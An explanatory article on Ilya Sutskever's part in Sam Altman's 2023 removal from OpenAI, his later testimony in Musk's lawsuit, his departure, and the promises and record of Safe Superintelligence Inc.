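# Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI and the founding of Safe Superintelligence Inc.

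## From the vote to remove Sam Altman to the launch of Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later he publicly said he regretted it. Altman returned and Sutskever lost his board seat. Sutskever stayed at the company for six months, almost entirely out of public view, before announcing that he would leave. In June 2024 he launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. He explained very little of this at the time, so any account of why he left has to start with his actions and their timing.

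### The board that could dismiss Altman

Sutskever was well known in his field before OpenAI existed. In 2012 he worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky on AlexNet, a program that learned from examples how to label images. AlexNet is commonly called AI's "Big Bang moment" (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). When OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever was its research director. By 2019 he was chief scientist and sat on the board.

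That year OpenAI's leaders decided that they would need billions of dollars, much of it for computing power, and they set up a company called OpenAI LP under the nonprofit to raise the money. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but their returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote the announcement, which stated that the nonprofit's board would control the company (OpenAI, 2019). Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even at the cost of their own stake. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake,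 and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

Microsoft later invested $13 billion and got no seat on the board. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out its directors, but OpenAI's investors could not, as Confino (2023) explained during the crisis in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Instead, the bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove board members, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the same week.

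In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were company executives. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for their own removal, so the independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to reach a majority of four. Shareholders had no vote, and the investors who intervened wanted the board removed and Altman reinstated, although some later press accounts wrongly say that shareholders tried to remove him.

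### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, four months before the vote, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new group that they would lead together. It would work on keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, under human control. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to steer it. Existing methods depended on people judging whether a model's answers were good, which they would not be able to do for a system much cleverer than themselves.

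Their four-year plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run it on a very large scale. They would train it partly by having other AI systems check its work, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, they would test the whole procedure by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether their methods caught these models.

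OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for this, spread over those four years. (Compute is computing power, which at this scale means access to large numbers of specialised chips.) The words "secured to date" limited the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It included no fixed share of later purchases, so the team's share of the total could shrink as OpenAI grew without the company breaking its promise.

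### November 2023, day by day

On the night of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned that night that Altman would be dismissed. As far as Brockman knew, nobody else in management did. These details come from the hour-by-hour account that Brockman posted on Friday, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reproduces in full.

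At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and on a second call Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

The board said in a statement (OpenAI, 2023) that it had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, whose departure was reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

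Some employees called the dismissal a coup. Sutskever said he understood the word but disagreed with it, and described the dismissal as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Asked whether such backroom removals were a good way to govern, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected both remarks the following Monday in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*.

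Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, executives and investors pressed the directors to resign and bring Altman back, but two deadlines for doing so passed. On Sunday, Altman was at OpenAI's office on a guest pass while Murati tried to rehire him and the board looked for her successor. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Before dawn on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. At 8:15 a.m. Eastern time, Sutskever posted on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He did not withdraw the charge that Altman had been less than candid, or say that it was mistaken.

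He also signed the staff's open letter to the board, and his name was twelfth on the copy that circulated that morning. The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them, unless all the directors, including Sutskever, resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. They complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. They also said the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

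Reports from that Monday give different numbers of signatures because the count grew all day. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported more than 500 in the morning, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave a final count of 747 out of 770 employees. Loyalty to Altman may not be the only reason nearly everyone signed. OpenAI had been a few weeks away from closing a share sale that valued it at $86 billion, and employees with stakes in the company had a lot to lose if the company fell apart. Leike said that he had worked through the weekend on the crisis and that the board should resign.

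By then two explanations of the firing were in circulation. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman had clashed over how fast to bring AI to market and how to limit the harm it might do, and that the dispute had come to a head around OpenAI's first developer conference on 6 November. Shear appeared to contradict this. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that the board had not acted over any "specific disagreement on safety", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) reported. Unlike Bloomberg's sources, Shear was named, but he was relaying what the directors had told him as they hired him, and each of the four may have had other reasons besides the one they shared. Outsiders could not settle the matter that week, when the 52-page memo that Sutskever had prepared on Altman's conduct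 was not yet public.

On Tuesday 21 November, Shear also asked for evidence and threatened to resign if the board did not produce any, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the shake-up. Late that night, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) counts four days from his firing to his return. The more common count of five days runs to Wednesday the 22nd, which was the date on the East Coast by the time the news spread.

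On Wednesday 29 November, Altman formally returned to his job. In a memo that OpenAI published that day, he named a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and bore him "zero ill will". He said Sutskever would no longer serve on the board, but that they "are discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Axios called Sutskever's future at the company uncertain in *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023). On 8 December, Taylor announced that the law firm WilmerHale would review what had happened.

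### From December 2023 to June 2024

Sutskever kept the title of chief scientist, and OpenAI announced no new role for him. Hetzner later wrote that Sutskever had "seemingly vanished from the public eye" until he resigned. It is unclear from reports of the time how much he worked in those months, or on what.

There is better evidence about his team. Five people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it had trouble getting computing power, and that this grew worse after the November crisis. Fortune also reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20%. The sources were anonymous, but they supported what Leike had already said under his own name. The timing suggests that the team's position weakened because one of its two leaders had tried and failed to remove the chief executive. It does not prove this, since the shortage had begun earlier and other groups at OpenAI wanted the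 same chips.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, one day after OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model, Sutskever and Altman announced that Sutskever was leaving. Sutskever wrote warmly about OpenAI and its leaders and gave no reason beyond a new project that meant a lot to him personally. Altman's message to staff, published by OpenAI (2024), was just as friendly and named Pachocki as the new chief scientist. Pachocki had been at OpenAI since 2017 and had led the development of GPT-4. When Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, Pachocki was one of the researchers who resigned in protest that day. Nobody at OpenAI publicly linked his appointment to that resignation, and his record would have made him an obvious candidate anyway.

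Leike resigned the same day. Hetzner (2024) reported the resignation on the morning of 15 May, quoting a post from the day before, although the Associated Press's June story on the launch, *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, says Leike left "days after" Sutskever. Leike's public criticism of the company came days later, on Friday 17 May. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that same week, ten months into a project it had planned to run for four years.

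On 19 June, 36 days after announcing his departure, Sutskever introduced SSI in a post on X. The company had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In a short statement on its web page, the three founders promised to build safe superintelligence and nothing else.

Levy had headed OpenAI's Optimization Team, and Gross had worked on machine learning at Apple from 2013 to 2017, according to *Ex-OpenAI star Sutskever shoots for superintelligent AI with new company* (2024). CDO Magazine (2024) noted that Gross had also co-founded the start-up Cue and been a partner at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. By 2024 he was mainly an investor in AI companies. Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, was not among the founders.

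## What Sutskever has said about his reasons, in public and under oath

Sutskever has explained at length why he wanted Altman removed in November 2023 but has said very little about why he left OpenAI six months later. The same grievances may lie behind both decisions, or he may have had different reasons for each. Nearly all the detail comes from a lawsuit in which he had to testify.

### Public statements

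In his farewell post of 14 May 2024, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and would share details later. Altman replied that the parting made him very sad, called Sutskever a dear friend, and also described his next project as "personally meaningful". The shared phrase suggests they had agreed on what to say, as companies and departing founders often do, so their warm words are weak evidence of what they thought.

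Sutskever's stated confidence in Altman is still odd, because six months earlier he had told the independent directors that Altman was a habitual liar and should go. He may have changed his mind or just been polite, but nobody asks him which in the published parts of his pre-trial testimony.

He has added little in interviews since then. When SSI launched in June 2024, Bloomberg asked him about his relationship with Altman, and he said only that it was good. In a long conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he talked almost entirely about research and SSI's plans.

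### The memo on Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned the company's nonprofit mission to enrich themselves and Microsoft, a co-defendant. On 1 October 2025, lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition in San Francisco. The transcript runs to more than 350 pages, of which fewer than 30 have been published as excerpts.

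Sutskever testified that he had talked to the independent directors about Altman, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. He compiled the 52-page memo and sent it to all three. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

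He kept the memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. At the time of the deposition, his lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo but had not given it to Musk's side, and the two sets of lawyers argued at the end of the day over whether anyone had asked for it.

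When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked how long he had been considering Altman's removal, Sutskever answered "at least a year", in an exchange that thezvi quotes. He would not call it planning, because removing Altman was not feasible for most of that time. He had been waiting until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam", and a run of board departures brought that about.

According to this answer, his doubts began by November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were therefore not started by the commercial rush that followed the release, though it may have made them worse, or by the developer conference that Bloomberg's anonymous sources cited.

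Press reports of Sutskever's later trial testimony differ slightly from his deposition. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence against Altman for about a year, while Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he did so for months. In the deposition, he said only that he had considered removal for a year, and he said he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The deposition is probably more reliable because it gives his own words. A year-long investigation would also be hard to reconcile with how little he said he had checked.

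### What he knew at first hand

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did several of the stories. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Murati was also the source of an unflattering claim about how Brockman had left an earlier job, which Sutskever did not check either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

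Eddy pressed Sutskever hardest on the memo's section about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The section's heading alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the DSB, the board that reviewed the safety of models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but that his knowledge was second-hand.

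Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be useful as an invitation to investigate further. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had.

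Sutskever knew about one episode firsthand, without relying on Murati. In the memo he accused Altman of pitting Pachocki against him, and in the deposition he said Altman had been telling the two of them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Altman might call this a misunderstanding.

Sutskever later said the process had been rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience. It could still have been rushed even though he had been thinking about removing Altman for a year. He had waited a long time for a board majority, and once he had one, the directors acted within weeks on evidence that nobody had tested.

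None of this makes the memo false. Murati, its main source, testified by video at the trial that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Her testimony is not independent support for the memo, but it does provide a first-hand account under oath of part of what Sutskever had second-hand. Toner and McCauley also testified about Altman's conduct. Toner said that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns, according to Fortune (2026). This matches his own account, in which he talked to the directors before they asked him for evidence.

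Altman denied the charge on the witness stand. Wang reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

### Why he supported Altman's return

Sutskever testified that he had not expected OpenAI's staff "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. He denied a newspaper article's claim that he had expected them to cheer. Within three days, nearly all the staff were threatening to leave.

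At the trial in Oakland on 11 May 2026, a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had reversed himself. He said he was concerned that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last attempt (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). This fits his deposition testimony about Toner's remark to the executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He therefore brought Altman back to save the company, and nothing in this reason implies that he had stopped believing the memo.

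In the deposition, Sutskever said he opposed another possible way out that weekend, a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The Information reported this when the deposition became public. By his account, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. He said Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, and when Eddy asked why, he said he just didn't want it.

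He also said that the other directors were a lot more supportive of the idea, Toner most of all, and that either she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. In a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, Toner called that part of his testimony false, said she had not arranged the call, and disputed his recollection of the other directors' positions. Reuters reported that he confirmed again at the trial that the talks took place.

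### What he said about leaving

Near the end of the deposition, Molo asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI. Sutskever replied that he had "a big new vision" and that "it felt more suitable for a new company". CTech, an Israeli technology news site, also reported this answer. A little later, Molo asked about the purpose of SSI, and Sutskever said it was to do "a new and different kind of research". Asked what that meant, he said he had a new idea of how to do things and wanted to try it.

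He says nothing else about leaving in the published excerpts. At the trial he called the Superalignment team's work "the most important work for the long term", but in Piedmont Exedra's report he does not connect the team's end with his departure or give any reason for leaving.

### How far to trust the testimony

Sutskever testified under oath while holding a very large financial interest in OpenAI. In the deposition he confirmed that he still had a stake and that its value had risen since he left, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. He had to disclose the value at the trial, and Reuters reported that he put it at about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. The stake made him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Musk was asking for $150 billion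 in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman, so a win for Musk could have cost Sutskever a great deal.

He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, because he had received no bills and did not know who else it would be. The person advising him on what to answer was therefore probably paid by one side in the case. This is not necessarily improper, since companies often cover the legal costs of former directors who have to testify about their time on the board.

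These interests matter more for some of his answers than for others. At the trial he said he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that its mission was "larger than" its structure. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026) called his testimony favourable to OpenAI, and on this point his money and his evidence lined up. On Altman's honesty they pulled in opposite directions. He confirmed damaging charges against the chief executive of a company in which he held billions of dollars of stock, which makes it more likely that he really did believe them in 2023. (He could hardly have denied it, with the lawyers holding copies of the memo.)

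His account of his departure can't be checked this way, because the published record has no memo from early 2024 setting out his reasons. A bland answer also suited him. If he had said that OpenAI was neglecting safety, or that he could no longer work with Altman, he might have hurt the value of his own shares and given Musk's lawyers something to use. His silence on both reasons is therefore weak evidence that he had neither.

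The questions also limited what he could reveal. The two sides were fighting over OpenAI's nonprofit status and Altman's honesty, and why Sutskever later left was a side issue. His lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about the board were irrelevant. At the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to Wang's live coverage. The lawyers therefore had little reason, and not much freedom, to ask Sutskever for his views on safety at OpenAI.

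Gaps in the transcript also make it harder to know Sutskever's reasons. In one excerpt, Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and bring Altman back. Sutskever asks whether the question is about his own reasons or the board's, and Molo says he wants the board's first. The next page contains no answer, and the excerpts then skip about 130 pages.

The outcome of Musk's lawsuit does not make the memo more or less credible either. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours in May 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge then dismissed the case. OpenAI won without the jury needing to decide whether Altman had lied to anyone.

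### Safety, working relationships or a new idea

People have attributed both Altman's firing and Sutskever's exit to a dispute over safety. Sutskever's own words give some support to that explanation of the firing. According to Piedmont Exedra, he wrote in the memo that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". At the trial, Reuters reported, he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", safe AGI included. But this is an argument about Altman's character. Sutskever was saying that people who are lied to and played off against one another cannot do difficult and dangerous work well. He did not say that Altman had released a particular model too early, or that the board fired Altman for moving too fast. The GPT-4 Turbo section comes closest to a safety complaint, but even there the charge was that Altman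 had lied about the review.

Thezvi concludes from the testimony that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and was about ordinary business issues. This seems right about safety, but calling the issues ordinary goes a bit too far, because Sutskever plainly thought it mattered more who ran OpenAI than who ran an ordinary business. He said in the deposition that choosing the person in charge of AGI would be a lot like choosing between politicians, and that it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. His opposition to the Anthropic merger also counts against a pure safety motive. The Amodeis had left OpenAI partly over how to handle the risks of AI, and someone who wanted above all to put more cautious people in charge might have welcomed them.

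The evidence that Sutskever left over a safety dispute comes mostly from other people. Leike resigned on the same day and said that Friday that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. Their team was short of computing power, and Sutskever thought its work was the most important in the long run. Some of this probably bothered him, but he has never said that it made him leave, and in his farewell post he was optimistic about OpenAI's prospects.

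Broken working relationships explain the firing better than anything else. Most of the known contents of the memo are about such breakdowns, between Altman and Murati, between Altman and Pachocki, and in an older quarrel over Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those demands were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

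The same thing could plausibly have led to his exit, but this is an inference from his situation, and he has never given it as a reason. He had written memos against the company's two most powerful executives, had lost, and would have had to go on working for them. Pachocki, the colleague he believed Altman had set against him, got his job. He did have some contact with Altman and Brockman after he left. In October 2025 he said he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year before, and to Brockman about 15 months before.

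The only reason Sutskever has given for leaving OpenAI is a new research idea. He has been consistent about this, calling it a "personally meaningful" project in May 2024 and a "big new vision" in his deposition. The idea does not explain why he wanted Altman fired, and he has never suggested that it did. There is no good reason to think he made it up, but it is compatible with both of the other explanations, because he did not say why a new company was more suitable. He might have wanted freedom from selling products, chips that OpenAI would not give him, or to be in charge. Molo did not ask him about this and moved on to the shares.

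## What Safe Superintelligence promised and what it has done

At SSI, Sutskever could arrange his work as he liked, so the company's conduct is some evidence of what he wanted when he left OpenAI. The founders made four promises in a short statement on the company's web page in June 2024: to have one goal and one product, work on safety and capabilities together, keep safety ahead of capabilities, and insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. By early December 2026, SSI had sold nothing and had turned down a buyer. It had published no research, so the public cannot tell whether its safety work is ahead.

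### One goal and one product

The founders called SSI a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would build safe superintelligence as its first product and sell nothing before then. In September 2024 Gross, then SSI's chief executive, told Reuters there would probably be no product for a few years, according to The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*. On 14 November 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. None had appeared by early December either.

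Sutskever has become less sure that the straight shot is the right plan. When Patel asked him in *Ilya Sutskever*, the November 2025 podcast interview, whether SSI still intended it, he answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race", since companies that compete for customers face difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had also come to think it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work, which he said is nothing like reading an essay about it. Over the previous year he had begun to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and he said this might change SSI's plans.

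Patel had a different reason for wanting early releases. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and Patel could not think of a technology that people had made safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. This answers only part of the objection, because users would find the faults of a superintelligent system in stages but would not have practised on weaker systems from SSI.

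SSI's official description of itself does not yet reflect his change of mind. In their joint announcement of July 2026, Nvidia (2026) and SSI still called SSI a straight-shot lab with one product. Sutskever had softened his position eight months earlier, in the Patel interview. A timeline in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) wrongly places that interview in July 2026, which makes the change look as though it came around the time he took Nvidia's money.

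### The August 2026 rumour

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides holds a stake in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company would launch its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the model or the lab. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but said this was unverified. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that people inferred from these three statements that SSI was about to release something.

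Detailed accounts of the model's design appeared within a day. Today's language models stop learning when training ends. They can use a document they are given, but reading it does not change their weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI's model could supposedly update its weights as it read. The newspaper's unnamed experts thought this might also make the model safer. A consultant told Globes that there was no proof of that, and that constant learning could change a model in unexpected ways.

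SSI confirmed none of this, and August ended without a launch. That month, FutureSearch estimated a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026. By mid-November, it had lowered its estimate to 5%.

The rumoured design resembles what Sutskever had described to Patel, which makes it plausible, but anyone who had heard the interview could have guessed it. SSI has confirmed only a far vaguer description, referring in the Nvidia announcement to "a new research direction" that should lead to powerful and "robustly aligned" AI.

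### Safety and capabilities together

The founders wrote that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems that need engineering and scientific breakthroughs. Work that improved both at once would be good evidence of this, but SSI has shown no results. The interview at least explains why Sutskever might think of safety and capabilities as one problem.

He believes that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. They score well on hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model brings back the old one.

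Sutskever suspects that the way companies train models is partly to blame. In pre-training, a model learns from so much text that developers hardly have to choose what goes in. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks that developers have to choose, and its solutions are scored. He thinks developers tend to choose tasks that resemble the tests they want the model to do well on. The result is like a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorises every technique, but would probably have a worse career than a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

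People need far less practice than models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone grading each attempt, because the teenager can sense how it is going. Researchers call this kind of running estimate a value function. It lets a learner abandon a bad approach early instead of waiting for the final score. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient but does not think they are the whole answer, because a model could learn the same things without one, but more slowly.

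Evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors had to do for millions of years, but it explains poorly how people learn mathematics and programming, which are recent. Sutskever inferred that people have some better general method of learning, and that a machine could have it too. He allowed that human neurons might do more computing than researchers think, which would make the method harder to copy. He said he had many opinions about how it might work but could not discuss them.

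Unreliable generalisation matters for safety because a model might learn human values in a fragile way, behaving well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. Sutskever asked whether this kind of unreliability might explain why alignment is difficult, but said that nobody could answer that yet. If it does, one discovery could make models both more capable and easier to align. The idea could fail, though, because a system could come to understand very well what people want without caring about it.

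He also imagines superintelligence as something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. A common view is instead of a finished system that can already do every job. Developers would release Sutskever's version before it had learned those jobs, and it would learn them through trial and error. Patel pointed out that if many copies learned different jobs and then pooled what they knew, the combined model could become superintelligent without redesigning itself. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, though he thought the speed was hard to predict.

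This would make safety testing harder. Developers normally test a model before releasing it, and those tests would not cover what it learned afterwards. SSI would need a way to check a system that keeps changing, and Sutskever did not describe one.

Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies improved models mostly by using more data and computing power. He expected current methods to go some distance further and then "peter out". He thought a system that learned as well as a person, and became superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. The slowdown he expected had not arrived a year later, when FutureSearch still described rapid gains at OpenAI and Anthropic.

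This fits the reason Sutskever gave under oath for leaving, which was that he had a new idea and wanted to try it. A researcher who thinks the industry's main method will stop producing improvements has a good reason to leave a company built on it, whatever he thinks of its safety record. But Sutskever gave this interview 18 months after he left, and he may not have held the same views in May 2024.

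### Keeping safety ahead

The founders promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while ensuring that safety "always remains ahead". To show they were keeping this promise, they would have to say how they measure capabilities and safety, and what they would do if capabilities got ahead. For instance, they could publish the tests a model must pass before SSI trains a larger one. SSI has published no safety methods, evaluations or rule for when it would stop. Neither its founding statement nor its notices name a board or state who could remove the chief executive, a notable omission given how Sutskever left OpenAI's board.

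OpenAI specified how much computing power it would give the Superalignment team, which allowed Fortune to report that the company had not delivered it. SSI has given no number for its safety work, so outsiders would find it much harder to tell if the company fell short.

SSI has released nothing, so it has not exposed the public to an unsafe product. This shows little about whether safety is ahead of capabilities inside the lab, because a company could build a dangerous system long before it tried to sell one.

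Patel asked Sutskever more than once how SSI would make superintelligence go well. Sutskever said SSI differed from other companies mainly in its technical approach, and that all the leading companies would eventually converge on similar alignment strategies. On that view, SSI would stand out for its new way of building AI, while its plan for making AI safe would end up much like other companies' plans.

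Sutskever wants the first very powerful systems to care about sentient life, and he thinks this may be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings might then be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so humans would be a tiny minority of those the system cared about. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion. He also thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but was not sure how to do it.

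### Insulation from commercial pressure

SSI could keep this promise by having enough money to operate without customers and by refusing offers that would end its independence. It has done both so far, although it now depends heavily on investors who also supply its computing power.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) announced its first $1 billion in funding on 4 September 2024. Its *Updates* (2025) lists the backers as NFDG, an investment partnership between Gross and Nat Friedman, along with Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel. FutureSearch puts the valuation at $5 billion. In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Alphabet and Nvidia also invested that month, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025), and Google's cloud business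 agreed to sell SSI access to Google's in-house AI chips.

SSI remained tiny for its valuation. It had about 20 employees in March 2025 and 50 that July, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, and Globes still reported just over 50 in August 2026.

While SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever told Patel that he had said no, but that Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross left on 29 June 2025 and joined Meta's new superintelligence lab. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. In a message to staff and investors, which SSI posted on 3 July, Sutskever wrote that the company had the computing power and team it needed, and that "we know what to do".

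Patel told Sutskever that people doubted SSI was making breakthroughs if a co-founder was willing to leave. Sutskever replied that the move had given Gross a lot of money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. Gross was mainly an investor, and the technical team reported to Sutskever, so Gross's departure is weaker evidence about the research than a senior scientist's would have been, but it does show that the promised insulation did not extend to every founder.

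Sutskever's refusal of Meta's offer is the best evidence in SSI's record of what he wanted. He gave up a large and fairly certain payment to keep running his own research, which would have been too expensive a choice for someone less committed to doing so. His OpenAI stake, worth billions, made this easier to afford. A wish to stay in charge explains the refusal just as well as a concern for safety does, and he may also have thought that SSI would be worth more later.

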